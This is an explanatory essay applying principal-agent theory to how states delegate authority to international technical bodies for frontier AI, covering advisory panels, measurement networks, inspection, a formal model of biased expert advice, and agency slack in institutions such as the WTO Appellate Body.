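# Delegation by states to international technical bodies for AI: a principal-agent analysis

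## What it means for states to delegate to a technical body

International technical bodies are organisations, panels and inspectorates that do specialised work for many governments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear plants, scientists on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change review climate research, and staff at the International Maritime Organization prepare the meetings where states agree shipping rules. Governments have begun to build such bodies for artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the President of the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They asked UN member states to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models cross certain levels of capability. Frontier AI means the most capable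 general-purpose AI models at a given time.

Principal-agent theory is the main tool that economists and political scientists use to study such arrangements. It concerns any case where one party gets another to act for it and cannot fully see or judge what the other does. The party that grants the authority is the principal, and the party that acts under the grant is the agent. (Software that acts on its own is a different matter, and goes by "AI agent" in full.)

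For example, twelve owners in a block of flats share a roof, a lift and a stairwell. None of them has the time or skill to look after these, so they hire a manager. The owners together are the principal and the manager is their agent.

### The definition, part by part

*Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) gives the standard definition of delegation to international organisations: "a conditional grant of authority from a principal to an agent" that lets the agent act on the principal's behalf. The grant must be limited in time or scope, and the principal must be able to revoke it.

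Delegation requires a grant of authority. An owner who is a plumber and mends a leak on the stairs unasked has done something useful, but nobody delegated the work. Bradley and Kelley (2008), in *The Concept of International Delegation*, apply the same test to charities and campaign groups, whose work can look just like that of an international organisation. They also distinguish delegation from a promise. The first 71 articles of the UN convention on migrant workers set out what states commit themselves to do. The convention then sets up a committee, and only the committee involves delegation.

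It is less clear whether giving advice counts as delegation, and the question matters a good deal for AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limit the UN AI Panel (the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI) to one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, plus thematic briefs. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members for three years, and they serve in a personal capacity, according to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. The panel cannot bind anyone. Edward Swaine, a legal scholar cited by Bradley and Kelley, reserved the term delegation for the power to develop binding rules, which would exclude the panel. Bradley and Kelley count non-binding work as delegation and treat legal force as a matter of degree. Their definition suits technical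 bodies better, because a body that can only advise still chooses what to examine, and states may act on its findings.

Hawkins and colleagues include the word "conditional" in their definition of delegation. Bradley and Kelley omit it because the limits on delegated authority vary so much from case to case. The limits do vary, but an analysis of how states keep control of an agent needs to include the conditions, because they are what states can enforce. States usually set them out in a mandate, the text that defines what the agent may and must do. A mandate can give the agent discretion, which is latitude the principal intends. Autonomy is the room for independent action that remains once all the controls are in place.

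A principal must be able both to grant authority and to revoke it. Hawkins and colleagues point out that the US Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but this doesn't make Congress the president's principal, because Congress never granted the presidency its authority. If Congress authorises the president to design environmental regulations, and can later take that power back, then it is the principal on that subject. States often have the power to revoke, but it is hard to use. A company's owners can dismiss their manager with a vote at the annual meeting, whereas states that want to unmake a treaty body may have to renegotiate the treaty, and one unhappy government can usually only leave. At some point revoking authority becomes so difficult that states no longer really have the power to do it, but it is hard to say where that point is.

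The last element, acting on the principal's behalf, limits who counts as a principal. Hawkins and colleagues reject the broader definition used by some economists, which includes everyone who can affect an agent's incentives and would make campaign donors the principals of legislators. Under that definition, almost any two parties that influence each other would qualify as principal and agent. A lift company that takes the manager to lunch may sway him, but it remains a third party. Similarly, an AI developer that lends its models to a government testing team may have great influence over the team's work without being its principal.

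The definition does not assume that agents are selfish. Hawkins and colleagues leave preferences unspecified and say that the approach fits well-meaning actors with limited information as well as greedy ones. For example, a manager who loves old buildings may spend far too much of the owners' money on stonework without being greedy.

### Hidden action, hidden knowledge and what they cost

Two gaps in information make delegation risky. Hidden action is conduct that the principal cannot observe. For example, the manager reports that he inspected the roof in October, but no owner checked whether he did. Hidden knowledge is something relevant that the agent knows and the principal does not, such as whether the roof needs replacing. It can exist before anyone signs a contract, since a manager bidding for the job knows better than the owners how competent he is. Economists call the problem of hidden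 action moral hazard, and the problem of hidden knowledge at the time of hiring adverse selection.

Hidden action and hidden knowledge call for different remedies. The owners might address hidden action by paying the manager by results, but results are a poor guide when luck plays a part, and a good deal of neglect will go unnoticed in a dry winter. Paying by results does little about hidden knowledge. If the manager says the roof has two years left, the owners need a second opinion from someone else who understands roofs.

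International technical work has both problems. A government that reads a test report on an AI model can't easily tell how hard the testers tried to make the model misbehave, and a year without an accident doesn't prove they tried hard. Most governments also can't tell whether a panel of scientists has given the right weight to a disputed finding, which is partly why they need the panel.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, worked out what such gaps cost. Their subject was the company, where managers run a business that shareholders own, but they thought the problem existed in all organisations. They divided agency costs into three parts:

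- monitoring, which is what the principal spends to watch and restrain the agent, including through budget limits and operating rules;
- bonding, which is what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or to make sure that the principal gets compensation if it fails;
- residual loss, which is the harm to the principal from the agent's remaining departures from what would have served the principal best.

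Suppose a perfectly faithful manager would be worth £10,000 a year to the owners. They pay £1,000 for a yearly check of the accounts. The manager buys insurance against his own mistakes for £500 and recovers it through his fee. He still gives the repairs to a friend's firm, which charges £1,500 more than the best offer. Agency costs are then 1,000 + 500 + 1,500 = £3,000, and hiring him still leaves the owners £7,000 better off. Replacing this check with a stricter £3,000 audit would cut the overcharge to £300 but raise agency costs to £3,800, so the owners do better to accept the larger overcharge. Jensen and Meckling define residual loss as what remains when both sides have chosen the best levels of monitoring and bonding, so even a well-run arrangement can involve some loss.

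States monitor a technical body through audits, reporting duties and budget votes. The body's secretariat incurs bonding costs when it opens its files to outside reviewers or bars its staff from paid work elsewhere. Residual loss is harder to apply to states. Jensen and Meckling expressed it in dollars, which works fairly well for shareholders because they all want the share price to rise. But twenty governments that wanted different things from a scientific report won't agree on how much they lost if the report disappoints them.

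### Pooling and plain coordination

States can also make binding decisions together without handing anything to an agent. Hooghe and Marks (2014), in *Delegation and pooling in international organizations*, call this joint decision-making among principals "pooling". If the twelve owners of a building agree to settle the colour of the stairwell by majority vote, they have pooled authority and need no manager. Drawing on the political scientist David Lake, Hooghe and Marks note that a state that delegates has to worry about an agent with its own agenda, while a state that pools has to worry about being outvoted. A veto protects a state from being outvoted but does little to make an agent work harder.

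Hooghe and Marks scored 72 international organisations on pooling and delegation for 2010 and found practically no correlation between the two (r = 0.02). The International Maritime Organization is in the top tenth for pooling because its member states adopt regulations by simple majority, but its staff of about 300 mostly provide secretarial support. In the Andean Community, a South American trade bloc, the secretariat drafts legislation and can take member states to court, while the members keep their vetoes over final decisions. The South Asian Association for Regional Cooperation has a secretariat but scores zero on both, so having a secretariat is weak evidence of delegation. The scores are based on formal rules about who takes part in decisions, so they probably measure less well the authority of bodies whose influence comes from their findings.

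Bradley and Kelley, however, count pooling as a form of delegation, because a state that accepts majority voting has granted authority to the group. They compare it to a legislature handing work to its own committees. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but keeping the terms separate makes it easier to see which danger a state faces at a given moment. For example, states were pooling authority when the General Assembly chose the members of the UN AI Panel, whereas the members act under a delegation when they write.

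When governments coordinate, they adjust their policies to one another without giving anybody the authority to decide for them. Bradley and Kelley say that the yearly summits of the Group of Seven involve minimal delegation at most, because the leaders grant the group no authority in advance, and that treaty conferences involve none. An example from AI is the first commitment of the *Paris Call for AI safety and security*, which the Élysée, the French president's office, published in November 2026. It says that policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Such a framework may well be worthwhile, but it does not by itself give anybody the authority to carry out checks.

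### One principal or several, and the chain between them

The owners vote at the annual meeting to give their manager one set of instructions. They form a collective principal, meaning several parties that must decide together before they can direct or punish one agent. If three of them also pay him separately to find tenants for their flats, those three are multiple principals in that work, because each has a private contract with him and can end it without asking the others. The time he spends on one owner's tenants leaves him less time for the other owners' tenants and for the roof.

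International bodies often have both collective and individual principals. The member states of the World Health Organization act as a collective principal when they adopt its budget. A government that also signs its own grant agreement with the organisation, such as one for a vaccination programme, is an individual principal as well.

States are themselves agents. Bradley and Kelley describe a chain of delegation that starts with citizens, passes through legislatures and executives to an international body, and can continue to private subcontractors. In the body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, for example, government delegates meet in a conference of all member states. A smaller executive council supervises a technical secretariat, which sends samples to outside laboratories. Everyone in the middle of the chain is an agent to those above and a principal to those below. Analysts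 usually pick one link and treat it as the whole chain. Lisa Martin, writing on the International Monetary Fund, took its executive board as the principal and its management and staff as a single agent.

The simplification is reasonable, but losses can build up over the full chain of delegation. One such chain runs from voters to governments, then to a governing board, a secretariat and finally outside experts. If the agent at each of those four links did nine-tenths of what its principal wanted, the voters would get about two-thirds of what they wanted (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Real losses needn't multiply this way, and a good secretariat can sometimes make up for a careless board.

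### Four kinds of technical body

Bradley and Kelley list eight types of authority that states delegate, from making treaties to giving advice, and warn that a theory that fits one type may not fit another. A shorter list is enough for technical bodies.

| Kind of body | What states hand over | In the block of flats | Existing example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Administration | Preparing meetings, keeping records, running a budget | A manager who pays the bills and calls the meetings | Secretariat of the International Maritime Organization |
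| Advice | Reviewing evidence and reporting on it | A surveyor who reports on the roof | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| Measurement | Running tests and supplying the results | An engineer who load-tests the lift | Monitoring stations of the nuclear test-ban treaty |
| Rule-making with inspection | Writing detailed rules and checking whether members keep them | A safety officer who writes the fire rules and enters flats to check | International Atomic Energy Agency |

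The main difficulty with delegating advice is hidden knowledge, meaning that the advisers know things the governments don't. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, says that governments want assessments attuned to political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence if their assessments are to be credible. Advisory bodies include the UN AI Panel and the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Some 30 governments have named experts to the report's advisory panel.

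Hidden action is a bigger problem when states delegate measurement, because the quality of a test depends on how carefully it is done. The relevant AI body is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes it as a group of institutes from nine countries and the European Union. Each institute answers to its own government, or in one case to the Union, so there are ten separate delegations, with little if any further delegation to the network itself.

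Measurement starts to become inspection when the body may say what a result means. Bradley and Kelley note that some monitoring bodies can only collect and distribute information, while others can declare whether a state has kept its obligations. An engineer who reports that a lift cable has lost a fifth of its strength has measured something. If the owners have also authorised her to shut the lift down, they have delegated much more. The signatories of the September call want an institution able to "enable verification", which could mean either measurement or inspection.

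## Why states delegate, and when expertise is worth the risk of bias

Agents cost money to choose and monitor, and they may still pursue their own aims, but states often use them anyway. Koremenos (2008), in *When, What, and Why do States Choose to Delegate?*, studied a large set of treaties from the UN's register and found that almost half delegate authority of some kind.

Hawkins and colleagues argue that states decide whether to delegate by weighing the gains against the losses. States are more likely to delegate as the gains grow. For a given gain, they are less likely to delegate as their preferences move apart, or when the voting rules don't match the real distribution of power among them. Hawkins and colleagues identify six motives for delegating, which are to draw on specialised knowledge, manage effects that cross borders, reach collective decisions that would otherwise stall, resolve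 disputes, make commitments credible and lock in a policy.

### Six motives

An agent that does the same job many times gets better at it than any newcomer, and an international agent can also draw on what all its members know. Interpol, for example, pools what police forces have learned about drugs and human trafficking. Bradley and Kelley argue that it has more expertise than any state could build alone.

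More expertise isn't always welcome, though. Malis, Rosendorff and Smith (2026), in *The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations*, model a body with one powerful state, like the World Bank, where the United States holds about 16% of the votes and Germany about 4%. The secretariat recommends projects and wants as many approved as possible. If its staff are poor at telling good projects from bad, the other contributors doubt its recommendations. It then needs the powerful state's support, and gets it by recommending projects that this state likes for political reasons. As the staff become more expert, the other contributors trust their advice more and the powerful state's support matters less. Past a certain level of expertise, the powerful state is better off leaving. If there is too little expertise, the others leave instead. The main version of the model makes the extreme assumption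 that the powerful state doesn't care at all whether projects work. A government that badly wanted accurate answers would accept a more expert secretariat.

The second motive for delegating is that one country's policy affects others. If a government fails to contain a new virus, it can spread to other countries, and the World Health Organization uses what its members know to plan for emergencies such as bird flu. Bradley and Kelley point out that this kind of delegation can increase a state's control over its own territory, since diseases and pollutants cross borders regardless of national law. But these cross-border effects are mainly a reason to cooperate, and two countries that share a river can agree to put less waste in it without hiring anybody. They need an agent only if they have a further problem, such as not trusting each other's measurements.

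States that agree on a goal can also get stuck on the details. An agent can write a draft for them or fill gaps as they appear. Brown (2009) reports in *Measuring Delegation* that staff at the body that polices the chemical weapons ban negotiate the separate agreements that govern inspections, and draft the budget and the rules for choosing which sites to inspect. Hooghe and Marks found more delegation in organisations with more members and in those that cover more policy areas, which fits this motive for delegating fairly well.

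However, whoever runs the process may also choose the result. Suppose the twelve owners of the block of flats are choosing a colour for the stairwell. Four rank the colours green, white, grey; four rank them white, grey, green; and four rank them grey, green, white. Green beats white by eight votes to four, white beats grey by eight to four, and grey beats green by eight to four. If the manager puts white against grey first and the winner against green, the stairwell will be green. He could get either of the other colours by changing the order, even though every vote would be fair.

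States also disagree about what treaties mean, and a neutral judge can keep a dispute from ending their cooperation. Koremenos found that states delegate dispute settlement more often than any other function. The genocide convention, for example, sends disputes about its meaning to the International Court of Justice. However, a state that expects to lose can refuse the court's jurisdiction in advance. *International Delegation and State Sovereignty* (Hathaway 2007) notes that many states ratified the convention with a reservation against that clause. States can also withdraw later, as the United States did in 2005 from the protocol on disputes over consular relations.

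The fifth motive is credibility. A government may mean its promise today but be tempted to break it in five years. If an outside body is likely to catch it, other governments have more reason to believe the promise now. The International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections largely serve this purpose. An agent hired for this purpose has to be independent of the states that hired it. Alter (2006), in *Delegation to international courts and the limits of recontracting political power*, uses Giandomenico Majone's term "fiduciary agent", which is close to what other writers call a trustee. However, the same limits burden some states more than others. Bradley and Kelley compare the Dominican Republic with Iran. Both accept the same limits on paper, but the Dominican Republic had neither the means nor the wish to build nuclear weapons. The states whose promises most need backing therefore have the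 most reason to resist inspection.

Locking in a policy looks similar, but here a government constrains its successors. If it expects to lose the next election, it can move a policy to an international body that the next government will find hard to leave. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, is hard to leave because membership of the court is tied to membership of the Council of Europe. Kiesow Cortez proposes that a government's interest in using international agreements to lock in reforms depends on how many people and parties at home can block a change.

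The obvious objection to lock-in is that it is undemocratic, since a later government may have won office by promising to change the policy. Hathaway replies to critics of delegation in general that states consent to it, so delegating is often an exercise of sovereignty rather than a loss of it. That reply seems weaker as a defence of lock-in, where the government that consented is not the one later bound by it. Lock-in can also fail, because a later government can leave the body. Malis and colleagues list UNESCO, the UN Human Rights Council and the World Health Organization among the bodies the Trump administration left.

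Researchers disagree about how well the six motives explain what states do. *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation* (Pollack, 2007) reports that one group of critics thinks the theory systematically fails to predict why and when principals delegate. Studies also differ on how disagreement between states affects delegation. Hawkins and colleagues expect states with very different preferences to delegate less. *International Cooperation, Information Transmission, and Delegation* (Awad and Riquelme, 2024) reaches a similar result with a formal model, in which states delegate only if their aims are close and they are fairly sure of each other's preferences. Yet Koremenos found that delegation to outside bodies increases with the number and diversity of the parties.

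These can be reconciled if they concern different tasks. States that disagree have more use for a judge and less use for an agent that makes policy, and judging is the task Koremenos observed most often. This is a guess, and treaty texts can't settle it because they record the tasks that states delegated, and the same task can serve several motives. An inspectorate, for instance, produces both knowledge and credibility.

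### Which motives apply to AI

Companies hold most of the detailed knowledge about frontier AI because they train the models and keep the training records. A government institute usually sees only what a company agrees to show it. This weakens the first motive for delegating. Interpol can collect what police forces know because those forces belong to its member states, but most members of an international AI body would not have the equivalent information to share.

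Such a body could still know much more than most governments do. Many ministries have few AI specialists, so it makes sense for them to share the cost of a testing team. But good scientists alone will not give the body as much knowledge as the companies have. It also needs the right to demand access from the companies, which only their home governments can easily enforce. So states that delegate in order to learn about AI soon face questions about inspection as well as expertise.

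AI has strong cross-border effects. People can use a model far from where a company trained it, so a country may be harmed by a system its government has no authority over. But as with the shared river, this is mainly a reason for common rules.

States have reason to delegate stalled decisions and disputes only when there are rules to fill in or argue about, and so far there are few binding international rules on frontier models. That could change quickly if governments build the common evaluation framework they promised in Paris in November 2026. Tests go out of date faster than treaty conferences meet, so somebody would have to keep revising them between meetings.

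Credible commitment may turn out to matter most. A government that slows its own developers will want evidence that rival governments are doing the same, which is presumably why the signatories of the September call asked for an institution that could enable verification. The problem of Iran and the Dominican Republic is more acute for AI, because only a few countries host companies that train frontier models. The rest give up almost nothing by promising to restrain such companies.

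A government that fears its successor will loosen the rules will be tempted to delegate in order to lock them in. This is risky because AI changes so fast. A threshold that covers dangerous models today may cover the wrong ones in three years, and the features that make it hard for a hostile successor to remove also make it hard for a friendly one to update.

### A model of the expertise motive

Economists have analyzed the knowledge motive in the most detail. A small model shows what a state gives up when its expert's aims differ from its own.

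Suppose a state has to decide how much testing a frontier model must pass before release, where 0 is no testing and 1 is the most anyone has seriously proposed. The right amount for the state is w. Only the agent knows w, and the state considers every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If the policy is x, the state loses (x − w)², so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent wants slightly more testing than the state should have. Its ideal policy is w + b, where b is its bias, and its loss is the squared distance between x and that ideal.

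With no agent, the state's best choice is the middle, x = 1/2. Its expected loss is then the average of (1/2 − w)² over the whole range, which is 1/12, or about 0.083.

Now suppose the agent can only give advice, and nobody can check it. The agent can't usefully report an exact figure. If the state believed the figure, the agent would report w + b to get what it wants. The state would expect this and subtract b, the agent would inflate its report further, and soon the state would learn nothing from the exact figure.

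An agent can sometimes give believable vague advice even when precise advice from it wouldn't be believed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that in equilibrium the expert in effect reveals only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The state then picks the middle of that range. For the advice to be believable, an agent whose w falls on the border between two ranges must be indifferent between reporting the lower and the higher one. Its ideal policy, w + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints. If the lower range has length ℓ and the higher one length m, the midpoints lie ℓ/2 below the border and m/2 above it, so the halfway point is (m − ℓ)/4 above the border. Setting this equal to b gives m = ℓ + 4b.

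Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one below it, which limits how many ranges there can be. With N ranges, these increases add up to 2N(N − 1)b, which must be less than the total length of 1. The most informative equilibrium has the largest N that satisfies this condition.

The expected loss follows from the lengths of the ranges. When w lies in a range of length ℓ, the average loss is ℓ²/12, and the chance of its lying there is ℓ, so that range contributes ℓ³/12. The lengths are spaced evenly around their average of 1/N, and adding up the N contributions gives

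expected loss from advice = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

When b = 0.2, two ranges are possible, since 2 × 2 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.8, which is less than 1, but three are not. The ranges run from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 1, so an expert who knows the exact answer can credibly tell the state only whether the answer is above or below 0.1. Once b reaches 0.25, the expert can't credibly tell the state anything.

Under full delegation, the agent always sets x = w + b, even if that puts x above 1, and the state loses b².

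Finally, the state can let the agent decide but put a ceiling on its choice. This follows Bengt Holmström's work on delegation, which circulated as a discussion paper in 1980. The best ceiling here is 1 − b. When w is below 1 − 2b, the agent gets its ideal policy and the state loses b². When w is above 1 − 2b, the agent would like to exceed the ceiling but has to stop there. The ceiling is the midpoint between 1 − 2b and 1, so it is the policy the state would choose itself if it knew only that w was in that range. The first case contributes b²(1 − 2b) to the expected loss and the second contributes 2b³/3, for a total of b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to 1/2.

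| Agent's bias (b) | No agent | Advice only | Ranges the adviser can distinguish (N) | Full delegation | Delegation capped at 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.083 | 0.016 | 3 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 2 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.054 |

### Choosing the agent and the mandate

In every arrangement that uses an agent, the state's loss rises with the agent's bias. Under full delegation, halving the bias cuts the loss to a quarter. A state choosing among equally able agents should therefore pick the one whose aims are closest to its own, which political scientists call the ally principle.

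The words "equally able" matter because the people who know most about a subject often have strong views on it. Suppose a ministry has its own adviser, who shares its aims completely but typically misses the right answer by 0.15. If the ministry follows her advice, the state's loss is about 0.15² = 0.0225. An international inspectorate that sees w exactly and has a bias of 0.1 produces a loss of 0.0087 under the best cap, so it is the better choice. With a bias of 0.2 the loss is 0.029, and the ministry should listen to its own adviser. Under full delegation, expertise is worth the risk of bias as long as the bias is smaller than the error the state would typically make without the agent. With no adviser, that error is about 0.29 (the square root of 1/12).

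The ally principle also fails when a state delegates to gain credibility. In *Delegation and the Ratchet Effect*, Currie, Levine and Rickman study a government that reimburses a contractor's costs. Such a government tends to tighten the terms once it learns that the firm could work more cheaply, so the firm has a reason to hide its potential savings. A regulator who is more willing than the government to leave firms a profit can more believably promise not to tighten the terms, so the government gains from the regulator's disagreement with it.

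A state can lose less by delegating a decision than by asking for advice. At a bias of 0.2, it loses 0.061 if it keeps the decision and 0.040 if it delegates. An adviser has a reason to hide some of what it knows, which an agent that makes the decision does not, and the state loses more from the missing information than it would have lost from the bias. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, established that a principal does better to delegate than to ask for advice, unless the conflict of aims is large relative to the principal's uncertainty. Governments nevertheless tend to see an advisory body as the safe option, and the General Assembly confined the UN AI Panel to advice.

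In the worked example, delegation is worthwhile up to a bias of about 0.29. If the range of plausible answers were twice as wide, the limit would be about 0.58. Governments are very uncertain about the right policy on frontier AI, so by this reasoning they should tolerate a fairly biased agent, provided the agent knows the answer.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto to limit an agent's bias usually makes the principal worse off, unless their aims conflict extremely. An agent that fears rejection proposes what it expects the principal to accept, so its proposals reflect less of what it knows.

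Dessein's ranking depends on the expert speaking directly to the person who decides. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* considers a minister who hears a junior expert only through a senior official with the opposite bias. The senior official blurs the expert's message in a way that weakens the expert's incentive to exaggerate. For some levels of disagreement, this filtered advice is better for the minister than delegation. A secretariat that edits a scientific report could in principle do the same for governments, but its own bias would need to have the right direction and size.

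The cap does better than both extremes at all three levels of bias. The difference is largest at 0.3, where advice is worthless and full delegation is worse than having no agent, but capped delegation still reduces the loss by about a third. The ceiling falls as the bias grows, from 0.95 to 0.8 to 0.7. At a bias of 0.5, the ceiling reaches 0.5, which is what the state would have chosen alone, so the agent is no longer useful. Dovis, Kirpalani and Sublet (2024) reach a related conclusion about national governments, finding that when policymakers' bias is large, it is best to give the executive the decision with a narrow mandate and little discretion. They point out that this goes against the usual view that people delegate to gain flexibility.

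Many inspectorates already work under something like a cap. Brown describes how states negotiate limits on routine inspections, such as letting inspectors visit only declared sites or only at certain times, or restricting their team and equipment. Inspectors use their own judgement within those limits.

To set a cap well, a state has to know the direction of its agent's bias, and it will often be unsure. Some mistakes do little harm. If the state sets a ceiling of 0.8 because it expects a bias of 0.2, and the agent turns out to have none, the state loses only about 0.003. Getting the direction wrong is worse. If the agent actually wants 0.2 less testing than the state does, the state needed a floor instead. The agent never reaches the ceiling, and the state loses the full 0.040.

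### When the assumptions fail

The model assumes that the agent sees w. For AI, more realistically, a company sees w and tells the agent something about it. Suppose the company wants 0.1 less testing than the state, the secretariat wants 0.2 more, and the secretariat has full power to decide. Each is fairly close to the state, but they are 0.3 apart, which is too far for unsupported advice to convey anything. The secretariat therefore learns nothing and chooses 0.7 every time, and the state loses about 0.123. The state would have lost only 0.031 if it had asked the company directly and made the decision itself. So a strict agent can be a poor choice if it relies on what companies choose to tell it.

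This result, like Crawford and Sobel's, assumes that nobody can check what the better-informed party says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts their approach with an older one, which Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom began in 1981, where people can withhold information but can't lie. Bias then matters much less. Suppose an agent wants more testing than the state does and holds proof of the true w. It will show the proof if w is very high, so a state that sees no proof concludes that w is not very high. An agent with a fairly high w then has a reason to show its proof too. The same reasoning applies to each lower value of w until silence means that w is 0, so the state learns w however biased the agent is.

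The argument holds only if the state is sure that the proof exists, since otherwise an agent can stay silent and say that it has found nothing. Even so, the difference between findings that others can check and those they can't is important for technical bodies. Another laboratory with access to the same model can rerun a test that the model failed, but it can't check a forecast of what models will do in five years that way. A body that mostly produces checkable results can be quite biased and still be useful, and a right to see the companies' own records would help it more than sharing the governments' aims more closely.

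Asking several advisers can also help. Suppose two experts both know w and both want more testing than the state does. The state announces that it will adopt the lower of their two figures. If one expert reports the truth, the other gains nothing by exaggerating, because the state will ignore the higher figure. Reporting less than the truth would move the policy further from what she wants, so honest reports are stable. But inflated reports are stable too, because if both experts inflate their figures by b, neither wants to lower the policy by reporting less. The method works best when the advisers cannot coordinate their reports and have no shared habit of overstating. Experts from the same small field, with the same training and perhaps the same funders, may not meet those conditions.

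The model also leaves out the work of learning w. Real testing takes staff and computing time, and an agent will do it only if it benefits. At a bias of 0.2, knowing w is worth 0.083 to an agent with full power to decide, in the same units as its losses, and 0.062 to an agent under the cap. It is worth only 0.005 to an adviser whose effort nobody can observe, because the adviser can skip the work and report that w is above 0.1, which is true nine times out of ten. This stronger incentive to test is another reason to let the agent decide rather than only advise.

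The effort needed to learn w is also a reason to avoid tight caps. At a bias of 0.3, knowing w is worth only 0.021 to the capped agent. If learning it reduces the agent's payoff by 0.05, the agent won't bother. It will choose 0.7 every time, and the state will lose about 0.123, much more than the 0.083 it would have lost with no agent. A state that gives its agent very little room because it distrusts it should consider whether the agent will still do the work.

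The assumption that fits states least well is that they can commit to accepting the agent's choice. Under full delegation with a bias of 0.2, the state can work out w by subtracting 0.2 from the agent's choice. It will then want to overrule the agent and set the policy at w. An agent that expects this has no more reason to be open than an adviser has, and the expected loss rises from 0.040 back to 0.061. Dovis and colleagues also attribute the advantage of a narrow mandate to commitment, because the mandate limits what policymakers can bargain over afterwards.

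Sovereign states can always refuse a finding. The best-known case is that of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq. Hawkins and colleagues note that the inspectors had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence. But they had little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council kept pressing them for particular results. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, cites a series of press attacks on Hans Blix, the chief inspector, which began before his teams arrived in November 2002. The United States invaded in March 2003, before the inspectors had finished.

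States can make refusal harder for themselves. Iran and the United States set aside money in advance for the tribunal that settles claims between them, so that neither could put pressure on it by withholding funds. Refusal also has consequences even when no law forbids it. Bradley and Kelley argue that an international body helps other states coordinate when they want to punish a government through sanctions or damage to its reputation. States can therefore commit themselves to varying degrees, and the true value of delegating lies between the table's figures for advice and for delegation. For a powerful state that cares little about its reputation on the issue, the value will be close to the figure for advice.

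## Agency slack: when the body does what states did not want

Hawkins and colleagues define agency slack as "independent action by an agent that is undesired by the principal". It is the opposite problem to a state overruling an agent that is doing its job. They divide slack into shirking, where the agent makes as little effort as it can, and slippage, where it shifts policy from what the principal wants toward its own preferences. The manager of the block of flats shirks if he reports on the roof without climbing up to look. Spending the lift money on stonework because he loves old buildings is slippage, even if he works very hard.

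Agency slack is an agent's use of its discretion and autonomy to act against its principals' wishes. An agent can have a great deal of autonomy and never use it this way.

Slack also differs from breaking the rules. Suppose the manager may spend up to £1,000 on a repair without asking the owners. If he pays a friend £900 for a job that another firm would do for £600, he stays within the limit but lets the owners down. If a pipe bursts while they are away and he pays a plumber £4,000 to stop the flood, he exceeds the limit but probably does what they would have wanted.

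### Telling slack from error and impossible orders

Some unwelcome results aren't slack. A manager who honestly misjudges the roof has made a mistake. If the owners vote to halve the repair budget and also to replace the lift this year, he has to disobey one of the votes. International bodies are often in this position. Barnett and Finnemore (1999), in *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations*, report a remark by the political scientist Robert Keohane that such bodies often adopt policies because they are weak and have no autonomy, rather than because they are strong.

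An observer who suspects slack has to establish what the principals wanted at the time, whether the agent knew it, and whether the agent could have done otherwise. The UN AI Panel's mandate, for example, limits it to non-prescriptive reports. If its members called for a ban on some type of model, they would know governments hadn't asked for this, and nothing would have forced them to do it. A thin test report on an AI model is harder to judge, because the testers may have been lazy or the company may have given them only two days with the model.

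Cortell and Peterson, in *Synthesizing Rationalist and Constructivist Approaches to International Organizations*, work out what a body's members wanted by starting with its charter and adding the members' public statements. Where the members form a collective principal, the group's wishes are the ones that count. This rules out some well-known accusations of slack. When UNESCO admitted Palestine as a full member in 2011, the US government blamed the secretariat and withheld its contributions. Member states had voted for the admission, so even if the secretariat encouraged it, the United States had mainly been outvoted by the other principals. Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, nevertheless treat the case as slippage.

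Cortell and Peterson look for staff who act unilaterally, against the intentions of the membership as a whole, and in a way the membership cannot overturn. The last condition seems to concern whether slack lasts, rather than whether it happened. A manager who overspends on purpose has slacked even if the owners get their money back. Cortell and Peterson also count it as slippage when staff persuade the members to change the mandate. This definition is too broad, since members who have changed their minds are getting what they now want.

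### How agents widen their room for action

In *How agents matter*, Hawkins and Jacoby (2006) complain that researchers have studied the controls on agents much more closely than the ways agents get around them. They add that some of these methods are not well hidden.

Bodies that reinterpret their mandate usually do so openly. The World Trade Organization (WTO) set up a seven-member Appellate Body to hear appeals in trade disputes, though it has been unable to hear new ones since December 2019 because the United States blocked appointments. When states negotiated the treaty that created it, most opposed letting campaign groups and other outsiders submit written arguments. The Appellate Body later ruled that the treaty gave it discretion to accept them. Cortell and Peterson recount that a large majority of WTO members objected, and that Mexico's representative said they had deliberately left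 this possibility out. But a few states, including the United States, liked the ruling, and overturning it required a consensus of all WTO members.

In November 2000 the Appellate Body went further and published a procedure for submitting such arguments in an asbestos case. The members called a special session, and its chair told the Appellate Body to use "extreme caution" in future. The Appellate Body then rejected all 17 submissions that had followed its procedure. By then it knew what most members wanted, and the rejections show that it could have acted differently from the start, which makes this one of the clearest cases of slippage in the literature.

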